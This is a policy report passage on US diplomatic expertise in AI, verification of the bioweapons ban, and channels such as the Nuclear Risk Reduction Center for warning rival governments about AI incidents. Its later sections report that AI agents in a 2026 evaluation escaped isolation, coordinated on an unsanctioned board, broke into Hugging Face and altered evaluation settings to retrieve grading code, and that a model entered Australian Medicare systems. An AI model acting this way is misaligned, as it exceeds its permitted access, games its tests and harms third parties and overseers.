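The department does not appear to have published how many AI specialists work in ACN or ET. The best staffing figures are for CDP, which works mainly on cyberspace and telecommunications. *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that CDP had funding for 108 positions in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. CDP trained more than 250 cyber and digital officers between 2023 and March 2025, and it set up a course at the Foreign Service Institute, the department's school for diplomats.

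An officer who took that course might understand network security and internet governance without having seen the results of an AI test. In April 2025, Love-Grayer still listed expertise as a challenge even for cyber work. The ambassador who led CDP had told GAO it would be hard to compete with private companies for people with the right skills.

Three months after that testimony, CDP lost at least half a dozen people in the July 2025 layoffs. According to CyberScoop, they included two strategists and five of the eight experts on bilateral and regional affairs. The department also dismissed AI experts from the technology envoy's office.

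The department has had trouble keeping scientists before. Nextgov's *IG* (2021) describes an inspector general's report on the office of State's science and technology adviser. Only two of the nine staff members had been there longer than 18 months, and three left in February 2021 alone. That office covered science in general, so the figures don't measure turnover among AI specialists. Fellowships bring outside scientists into the department, but usually for only a year or two, so they add to the turnover. It is unclear how many fellows have worked on AI in the arms-control bureaus.

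Diplomats also change jobs often. James O'Brien, a former assistant secretary for Europe, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2025 that a third of Foreign Service officers "change over" every year. At that rate, an officer would spend about three years in a post and leave soon after learning the technology, which would have changed a lot in that time.

Rotation probably does less damage in the arms-control bureaus because civil servants hold most of the jobs. State Department OIG's *Inspection of the Bureau of Arms Control* (2004) found only two Foreign Service officers in that bureau's Washington posts. This staffing keeps knowledge in the bureaus, but it also means that few diplomats take that knowledge to embassies and that layoffs of civil servants are especially damaging.

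Even before the layoffs, few of these employees worked on new technology. Yleem Poblete, who led AVC in the first Trump administration, testified alongside O'Brien that "small components" of the T family worked on emerging security challenges, while the rest focused on nuclear arms control and agreements that had mostly lapsed. The department created ET partly to correct this.

State's 2026 data and AI plan includes AI training for diplomats, but MeriTalk describes the plan as being about using AI at work, through a department chatbot, research tools and simulations. Using a chatbot every day may give diplomats a better sense of its mistakes, but it won't teach them how to verify another country's military software.

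### Borrowing from the nuclear laboratories

The arms-control bureaus have never had all the technical knowledge they needed in-house. In nuclear talks, State leads the negotiation, intelligence agencies monitor the other side, and the Pentagon supplies the inspectors. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, develops the instruments.

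GAO's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023) explains how inspectors under New START counted the warheads on a missile without seeing them. The host country covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the bumps under the cover. If there were more bumps than declared warheads, the host could ask the inspectors to use a neutron detector to confirm that the extra object was not nuclear. To agree to such a procedure, diplomats needed scientists who could tell them what the detector would and would not reveal.

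NNSA's laboratories answer to the Energy Department, so State can get a second opinion when it disagrees with the Pentagon. State officials told GAO that a successor to New START would probably rely on the same core measures, while Pentagon officials thought it would also need more advanced technology to cover warheads in storage. NNSA and its laboratories had tried out the simpler tools in a 2021 exercise and judged them ready for a likely successor treaty, but they expected some of the more intrusive tools to take another five to ten years. The Pentagon may still have been right about stored warheads.

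This arrangement has drawbacks. NNSA sets its own research priorities, and State officials confirmed that the readiness of NNSA's tools affects what they can propose to another government. NNSA's research office spent nothing on arms-control verification in fiscal year 2020 and $18.3 million in 2022, so a negotiator's options may depend on budget choices that another agency made years earlier. The laboratories also have their own interests, as their bargaining over nuclear tests in 1993 showed.

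NNSA is also short of people. According to FEDmanager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff*, the agency's budget plans through fiscal year 2026 included about 200 fewer positions than a 2020 study had called for. Its nonproliferation office had trouble keeping scientists because of the workload.

The State Department can pay for some research through its Key Verification Assets Fund, which Congress created in 1999 and which accepts proposals from laboratories, universities and companies. The department's *Key Verification Assets Fund Program* (2024) listed AI and emerging technology among five topics. In an earlier call, issued when the bureau was still named AVC, the department asked for studies of technical ways to verify limits on AI and autonomous systems. Officials had identified the right problem, but the fund's projects from 2021 to 2023 cost an average of $213,000 each, which might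 pay for one or two specialists for a year. The fund does not seem to have publicly produced a verification method for AI.

### Why military AI is different

No group of laboratories has spent decades working out how to verify limits on AI. The Energy Department's laboratories study AI, but the people who know how a particular military system performs and how it fails mostly work for the Pentagon or its contractors.

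Intelligence agencies can't fill much of the gap with satellites. GAO reported that nuclear warheads are already hard to monitor by satellite because they are small, as are missiles such as Russia's Iskander because they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Military AI presents both problems, since satellites can't photograph software and a drone that needs a human to approve each strike can look identical to one that doesn't.

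Relying on the Pentagon for technical advice can shape the State Department's position well before anyone debates it. Pentagon officials might say that requiring human approval would make a weapon too slow. They could be right about a system that shoots down incoming missiles and wrong about one that hunts parked vehicles. A State official with no engineer to consult could not easily tell the two cases apart, and might drop the requirement for both. If a company said that outside testing would expose its trade secrets, the same official would struggle to judge whether a narrower test would avoid the problem.

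The Political Declaration fits this pattern, since the Pentagon supplied most of the declaration's ideas and much of the agenda for the only full meeting on it. State may have had other reasons to accept the Pentagon's standards, including the president's policy and the need for clearance. But officials who have only one detailed standard to work from are unlikely to propose a stricter one.

The Pentagon's knowledge can also lead it to favor limits. Engineers who have watched a system fail may want more testing than diplomats would think to ask for. But State would hear about those failures only if the Pentagon chose to share them.

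### An AI system to verify the biological weapons ban

In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly an American-led campaign to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. Its centerpiece would be an AI system for checking compliance, one "that everyone can trust". In 2001 the United States had rejected the last serious attempt to add inspectors to the convention. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the proposal as a "meaningful opportunity" for people who wanted a stronger convention.

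AI could plausibly help. The Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that, without formal inspections, it could analyze the relevant data faster and on a larger scale than human analysts can. The results would be hard to interpret, because vaccine and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment. Lewis notes that earlier proposals even considered restricting breweries.

If ten of 10,000 laboratories did secret weapons work, an AI system that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would identify nine weapons laboratories and about 100 innocent ones. Investigating them all would require inspectors or some other access that the convention does not provide. Negotiators who heard only that the system was "99 percent accurate" might not realize that most of the laboratories it flagged would be innocent.

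Annett, Giordano and Melley argue in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) for purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit and that humans oversee. They think AI can support analysts but can't replace human judgment on whether a country is complying.

The administration said little more for over two months. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by someone who had attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, reports that the White House and the State Department published no document explaining the idea. On December 15, DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva with officials from the Pentagon, the health department and the Energy Department. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion question.

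DiNanno said AI could help governments fill out the convention's annual information forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these uses are sensible, but few would verify anything. In a working paper nearly two years earlier, the United States (2024) had said that the information forms "do not constitute verification" and only promote transparency. According to The Trench, DiNanno mentioned verification at the end without connecting it to AI, and the speakers avoided questions about how to show that such a system worked.

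In March 2026 DiNanno told the Senate that officials were trying to make the system a reality "in the very near term". That June, ACN invited outside groups to propose safeguards against the misuse of AI models for chemistry and biology, according to a State Department notice (2026). This is useful work on a related danger, but it doesn't involve using AI to check compliance.

When the convention's working group opened its August session, the only working paper available was from Iran and dealt with another subject, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). On the first day, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification. The session ended with only a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last five days of talks were due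 to begin on December 7.

By early December 2026, more than fourteen months after the announcement, the United States had apparently published no prototype, technical design or working paper for the system. Officials may have built something in secret, but a system that "everyone can trust" would eventually have to be open to other governments.

Lack of expertise is only part of the explanation. The president seems to have announced the idea before anyone had designed it, and American doubts about binding verification suggest limited enthusiasm for what the system is meant to support. Russia and Iran have also held up the talks. But expertise was scarce outside State too. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that early staff cuts depleted a White House biosecurity team of as many as 30 people under President Biden, and that by August the White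 House was trying to rebuild its defenses.

### Are good advisers enough?

One could reply that diplomats have never needed to be scientists. New START's negotiators did not have to build neutron detectors, and a skilled engineer might be a poor judge of what Russia or China would accept. Lewis thinks the main obstacles to an AI agreement are political. Leaders would have to see the same danger and agree to deal with it, and even technical safeguards would need every party's consent. The test ban supports this view, because experts had a treaty text ready in 1962 but had to wait for Khrushchev to change his mind.

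This is a good argument against training every diplomat as an engineer. But an official needs to know enough to choose advisers, ask them useful questions and notice when an adviser has an interest in the answer. Someone senior also has to listen to the people who have this knowledge. Schwartz and Wier write that presidents of both parties have given important arms-control negotiations to special envoys outside the T family, and that the envoys sometimes ignored its specialists.

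Advisers can also do some of the diplomacy themselves. American and Russian laboratories once worked together on verification, and people GAO interviewed said this helped overcome Russia's reluctance to use technology for inspections. Similar work between AI researchers might be worth trying before formal talks, although governments would worry about giving away secrets.

There is less evidence for the other remedies. Training has reached many officers, but Love-Grayer said in 2025 that it was too early to tell whether CDP's efforts were producing measurable progress. In 2014 State's inspector general recommended a multiyear workforce plan for ISN. The inspector general's office lists the recommendation as implemented, but the plan did not protect the department's specialists from the 2025 cuts.

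Outside groups can also help. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that nongovernmental organizations can translate science into terms that delegations can negotiate over. NTI is such an organization and has a stake in the argument, but many delegations to the Biological Weapons Convention do have few people and little money.

Independent advisers with access to secret information are the closest thing to a proven remedy. In 1995 the JASON scientists could examine the case for small nuclear tests because the energy secretary controlled the laboratories and wanted an answer. A similar panel on military AI would need the Pentagon's test results and probably AI companies' models. The secretary of state can ask for both but can't order anyone to hand them over.

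## Could the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center carry warnings about AI incidents?

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) could carry warnings about AI incidents and could start sending them to Russia without a new agreement. But it has no link to China, the main American rival in AI. A message service also can't help until a company notices what its system has done and tells a government. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though neither has said publicly who will run it.

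### A center for routine messages

In 1983 a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each run a center that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), officials at the centers would also have explained actions that the other side might misread, stayed in contact during an attempt at nuclear terrorism, and discussed nuclear doctrine and forces.

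The two governments settled for something narrower. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had championed the zero option, and Robert Linhard of the White House led the American side in the final talks, according to a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1987). The Pentagon had little reason to object, since the centers would not limit any weapons. Secretary of State Shultz and his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement on September 15, 1987, and both centers opened on April 1, 1988. The American center is in the State Department, and the Russian center is in the Ministry of Defense.

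The NRRC handles written messages between governments, mostly notices that treaties require. The introduction to the State Department's *Agreement … on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* explains that the centers were not meant to manage crises. The leaders' hotline, which dates from 1963, is a separate link reserved for heads of government.

Under a 1971 agreement, each country must tell the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. It must also announce certain missile launches in advance. In 1987 the two governments moved only the launch notices to the new centers. Urgent messages under the agreement, such as those about accidents, were still to go mainly through the hotline. An AI incident is more like an accident than a scheduled launch, so carrying AI warnings would give the NRRC work that its founders mostly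 left to the hotline.

The rules would allow the centers to carry warnings about AI incidents. The United States or Russia may send other messages through them as a gesture of goodwill, and the two can agree to add to the list of required notices. On September 11, 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut normal military communications with Russia just as American forces were going on higher alert. The United States used its center to tell the Russian defense ministry that the alert was "not directed at Russia", TIME reports.

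Foreign Service officers, civil servants and technicians staff the center in three eight-hour shifts. The agreement with Russia requires an officer qualified in Russian to be on duty at all times, and the staff also translate German, French, Spanish and Italian. By 2012 the center was exchanging information with more than 55 governments, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). In those years it transmitted more than 7,000 treaty notifications a year, which came to roughly 15,000 messages, or about 40 a day.

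### One missile test, from California to Moscow

Before the US Air Force test-fires a long-range missile from California toward the Marshall Islands, a 1988 agreement, reprinted by Russian Life (2009), requires the United States to notify Russia through the centers. The notice must arrive at least 24 hours ahead and give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay to the launch doesn't require another notice.

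The Pentagon drafts the notice and sends it to the NRRC. *NRRC Watch Center*, an archived State Department page, describes a watch officer proofreading the draft and checking that it has the right format and meets the treaty's terms. Other staff review it, and the center transmits it in English within the period the treaty allows. Officers in Moscow then translate it and pass it on, presumably to the people who watch Russia's early-warning screens.

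A Russian notice follows the same route in reverse. A communications officer in Washington receives it and hands it to a watch officer, who translates it and writes a cable. After a review, the cable goes to the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and to other offices that need it. If the message is urgent, the watch officer calls those offices before the cable is ready.

Every type of notice has an agreed layout and standard wording, so the drafter doesn't have to invent phrases and the reader knows where to find the date and place. For some notices, a computer can do much of the translation.

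The receiver can also check the message. Russian radars and satellites should detect a missile near the announced time and place, so Russia would soon learn if American notices were often wrong. Decades of accurate notices give each side some reason to believe the next one. A new AI channel would have no such record when it carried its first warning.

### What survived the end of New START

By early 2023 the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, about 2,000 a year. Russia then suspended its participation and stopped sending them, and the United States stopped sending most of its own that June. But Russia said it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement, and the United States said it would do the same and also keep giving notice of major exercises.

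Neither commitment depended on New START, so the treaty's expiry in February 2026 did not end them. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires each party to give 14 days' notice of one large exercise involving heavy bombers each year. It has no end date, and a party that wants to leave must give a year's notice. Neither government appears to have done so.

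| Exchange through the NRRC | Other party | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New START data and notifications | Russia | Stopped in 2023; treaty expired in 2026 |
| Long-range missile launches | Russia | Agreement has no end date |
| Major strategic exercises | Russia | Agreement has no end date |
| INF Treaty notices | Russia and three other former Soviet states | Ended with the treaty in 2019 |
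| Open Skies flights | Treaty members | United States left in 2020 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention notices | The convention's secretariat in The Hague | Convention still in force |
| Cyber incidents | Russia | Still among the center's tasks in late 2024 |

China has no comparable link with the United States. The two countries have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a telephone link between their defense ministries since 2008, but both depend on someone senior agreeing to talk. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China gave the United States some warning before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024, but it has not agreed to do so every time.

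The nuclear talks that might produce a regular link have barely begun. The two governments have held no formal arms-control talks since Stewart met a Chinese counterpart in November 2023. China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement had no timetable.

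Many experts told TIME in 2023 that a risk-reduction line to Beijing would be realistic. The NRRC was already testing machine translation in case it needed languages it could not staff around the clock.

### The cyber link of 2013

The United States and Russia have already extended the use of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to cyber incidents. In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin announced that each country could use the centers to ask about a cyber incident of national concern that appeared to come from the other's territory. They also arranged for their technical teams to exchange information about malicious software and set up a telephone line between senior White House and Kremlin officials.

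The arrangement was meant to let one government ask the other about an incident before retaliating. If hackers shut down a power station and the attack seemed to come from Russia, American officials could send an inquiry and Russian officials could investigate. Neither side had to report its own operations, accept blame or answer truthfully.

Its one well-known use came on October 31, 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. Obama had already warned Putin in person about Russian interference, and US intelligence agencies had publicly accused Russia of hacking. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the administration then sent a message through the centers. In it, the administration said the United States had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia aimed at election systems and would consider interference unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day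 but replied only after the election, denying the accusation.

The link worked as a message service. American officials knew their warning had reached the Russian government, and Russia could not later claim to have missed it. But the United States learned nothing that helped it identify the hackers, and the reply came too late to matter. Some of Obama's aides believed the administration's warnings had discouraged attacks on voting systems. This is hard to confirm, because Russian leaders may never have planned such attacks.

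The 2016 case is also an imperfect guide to AI. The United States was accusing Russia of deliberate interference, which Russia had good reason to deny. The most useful AI warning might be a government's admission that one of its own companies had lost control of a system. That government might want the other side's help, or at least its patience.

The cyber role outlasted the quarrel. A visitor from the National Defense University still listed international cyber incidents among the center's subjects in December 2024, in Gamberini (2024), *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*. (The center added "National" to its name in 2021.)

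### What an AI warning would need to contain

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm that another state could notice, suffer or misread. That definition is useful for discussion but too loose for a watch officer to apply. A workable rule might require a notice when an AI system has entered, changed or disabled a computer system in another country without permission, or when its behavior elsewhere could reasonably look like a foreign attack. Governments could report other events voluntarily.

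The rule should depend on what the system reached, because nobody may know on the first day how much damage it did. An intrusion into a hospital network or a military computer would count even if the AI apparently copied nothing.

| | Missile launch | AI incident, in this design |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice | A planned test of a long-range missile | Unauthorized access abroad, or behavior that could look like an attack |
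| Who knows first | The military | Usually a company or the victim |
| Deadline | At least 24 hours before launch | Within 24 hours of discovery, with a fuller report in a week |
| Contents | Date, launch area, impact area | Times, systems reached, operator, whether the AI is still active |
| How the receiver checks | Radar and satellites | Its own computer logs |

A government that sends notice of a missile test also controls the missile. Before a government can warn others about an AI incident, the company has to report it, and this takes a domestic law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is much too slow for a warning meant to prevent retaliation, and a state office would still have to pass the report to Washington.

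The first notice should stick to facts the sender can establish quickly. It would give the date and time of the intrusion and of its discovery, name the company or agency operating the AI, list the systems the AI reached, and say whether the operator had shut it down. Confirmed and suspected details would go in separate boxes. The form would leave out why the AI acted as it did, because engineers may need weeks to work that out.

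The sender could include in the notice the network addresses the AI used and digital fingerprints of any files it left behind, which the receiving government could check against its own records. A match would show that the intrusion happened roughly as described, but it would not prove that nobody had ordered it.

Governments would also need a form for questions. If China found an unfamiliar AI agent in a port's computers, it could send the evidence it had and ask whether the agent belonged to an American developer. The 2013 cyber arrangement allowed questions like this. An AI version could improve on it by setting a deadline for a first answer, even if the answer was only that officials were still checking.

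Other agencies draft the notices the NRRC sends now, and they could do the same for AI incidents, so the NRRC's staff would not have to judge the incidents themselves. Someone would still have to decide quickly whether a company's account of an incident was plausible, and the State Department has few people who could do that.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

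Both companies are American, but developers all over the world use Hugging Face, including Chinese companies that publish their models there. A foreign security service that saw hundreds of coordinated intruders on the platform might well have suspected a government operation. The second part of the rule would therefore require a notice.

If OpenAI had told federal officials as soon as it recognized the break-in, they could have sent China and Russia a notice within a day, saying that an American company's agents had entered Hugging Face during a test. They could have listed the hours and network addresses involved, stated whether the company had stopped all the agents, and said that they knew of no government involvement. A week later, they could have sent a second notice estimating the number of agents and naming any foreign users whose data the agents had reached.

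Foreign governments could have checked only part of this. Most of the relevant logs belonged to OpenAI and Hugging Face, so a Chinese official would have had to trust American companies or obtain records from Chinese users. METR's investigation would have helped, because METR worked for neither government, but it was not published until August. A standing arrangement for outside investigators to confirm the basic facts within days would make such notices easier to believe.

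Under this design, the United States could report one related incident but would not have to. On July 19, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. This was a serious failure of control, and OpenAI's regulators would want to know about it. But it stayed inside the company, and another state was unlikely to be harmed by it or mistake it for an attack.

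### The Medicare breach

The other case had a foreign victim from the start. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed records tied to individual patients.

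The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The rule would clearly cover this breach, because an AI system entered a foreign government's computers without permission. A threshold based on damage might have excluded it. The 24-hour deadline would run from when OpenAI discovered the intrusion, which may have been well after June, so the notice would have to give the dates of both the intrusion and its discovery. Otherwise a company could appear to have reported promptly even if it had missed the intrusion for months.

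A hotline would not have fixed the delay. Australia is a close American ally, and the two governments talk every day through embassies, intelligence agencies and cybersecurity offices. OpenAI could also have contacted the Australian agency directly. The warning could have arrived within an hour by any of these routes. The company lacked a firm duty to tell someone, with a deadline and a penalty for ignoring it.

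The comparison suggests that an official notice through a center like the NRRC would be more useful between rivals than between allies. A rival government may see a company's message as a trick, or the message may never reach the right official. Between allies, the company can warn the victim and both governments itself. The Hugging Face case was the better candidate for the NRRC because China or Russia might have misread what they saw, even though the direct victim was American.

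### Why companies and governments might stay silent

A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence against itself. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. Lawyers who expect such a suit will want to review every sentence of a report before the company sends it. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by promising pilots some protection from penalties if they report unintentional violations. Legislators could protect a company's first notice of an incident in the same way without excusing the failure itself.

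Governments also have secrets to protect. From a notice, a rival would learn that an American model can defeat a certain defense, and perhaps that a certain network is badly protected. Messages through the NRRC are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, but that only keeps them from third parties, not from the rival receiving them. The sender could say which systems the AI reached and leave out the method. This would reduce the risk but give the victim less help in fixing the vulnerability.

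Blame can also be uncertain. Someone may steal a model or download a free one, run it on rented computers in another country, and route the attack through several more. The developer might have no records of it. The United States would then have to say that a model of American origin was probably involved and that nobody knew who was running it. In some political climates, that would be less reassuring than sending no notice. The argument for sending one anyway is that the receiver may discover the model's origin by itself and wrongly guess who was running it.

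The hardest problem is getting the other government to believe the warning. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could officially blame a runaway AI through the incident channel, so its rival may treat even honest warnings as excuses. A warning is harder to dismiss if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and includes details the victim can check. But neither speed nor detail can show what a government's leaders secretly ordered, and a single exposed lie could destroy trust in the channel for years.

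Using the channel regularly would probably build more trust than improving the wording of its messages. The NRRC's missile notices are believable partly because there are so many of them. AI incidents are hopefully rarer, so the two sides would need other messages to send, such as practice messages and advance notice of large tests in which AI agents attack real or realistic networks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar point about Washington and Beijing, arguing that they first need a habit of talking.

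### The American and Chinese channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides kept American chip export controls out of that discussion. The proposal covered incidents that threatened national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

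Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls these talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries. They are the first under the current administration, but Biden's officials met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. Roytburg also points out that Trump was rejecting AI guardrails in public while his officials discussed them in private.

Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling these "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council calling them "AI incidents". The difference may only reflect Trump's taste, but it could cause trouble when officials have to decide which systems the channel covers.

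Bessent gave more detail on November 10. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. The 2013 cyber link never required this kind of warning. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also said the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release.

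A week later, public documents still did not specify which incidents to report, who would staff the channel or what anyone should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, summarized by EconoTimes, that without shared answers, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

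Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had not gone into a specific definition of superintelligence. As of early December, neither government appears to have published a list of reportable incidents or announced that the channel was open.

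Treasury has been the public face of this work. The State Department's arms controllers may have advised on it, and the NRRC would be an obvious place to put the American end because it already has round-the-clock staff, secure equipment and tested procedures. But the NRRC does not list Chinese among its working languages, and Beijing might dislike an office whose name and history suggest nuclear rivalry. A new office closer to the White House could get the president's attention faster but would have to learn routines that the NRRC has practiced since 1988.

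### Other proposals and the Manchester Compact

Experts proposed measures like these before the incidents of 2026. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on encounters at sea. Their proposal would set rules for how armed ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near one another, but it would do little about an AI agent that escapes from a company's test.

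Sarah Shoker and colleagues (2023) included both crisis hotlines and incident sharing in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the record of a workshop that OpenAI held with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. A hotline is for an emergency in progress, while incident sharing lets developers and governments learn from failures afterward, when speed matters less and more people can read the report. IST, the research group where Kelly and colleagues work, has a project called CATALINK to build a crisis communications system that would keep working when ordinary networks fail.

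In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

| Proposal | Who would take part | What it would carry | Main gap |
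|---|---|---|---|
| NRRC extended to AI | United States and Russia at first | Notices and questions in fixed formats | No link to China |
| US-China channel | United States and China | Quick warnings about serious incidents | No published threshold or staffing |
| Horowitz and Scharre's agreement | Countries with autonomous forces | Rules for encounters between military systems | Leaves out company AI |
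| CATALINK | Governments that adopt it | Messages in a crisis | Does not define an AI incident |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Disclosure of risks and incidents | Not yet negotiated |

Of these, only the compact could have covered the Medicare breach directly, because Australia and the United States both belong to the G20. Members that promised to disclose incidents would need to make their companies report them, and that step was missing in the Medicare case. Independent checks could also make disclosures more believable to governments that distrust the sender.

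But the G20 includes China, Russia and the United States, and a text that all three accept may be vague about deadlines and what counts as an incident. The Trump administration has told foreign leaders that it opposes robust AI regulation, so it may resist a compact that puts new duties on American companies. Disclosure is also slower than an alert. A government could keep a promise to disclose incidents by publishing an annual summary, long after another country had decided how to respond to what looked like an attack.
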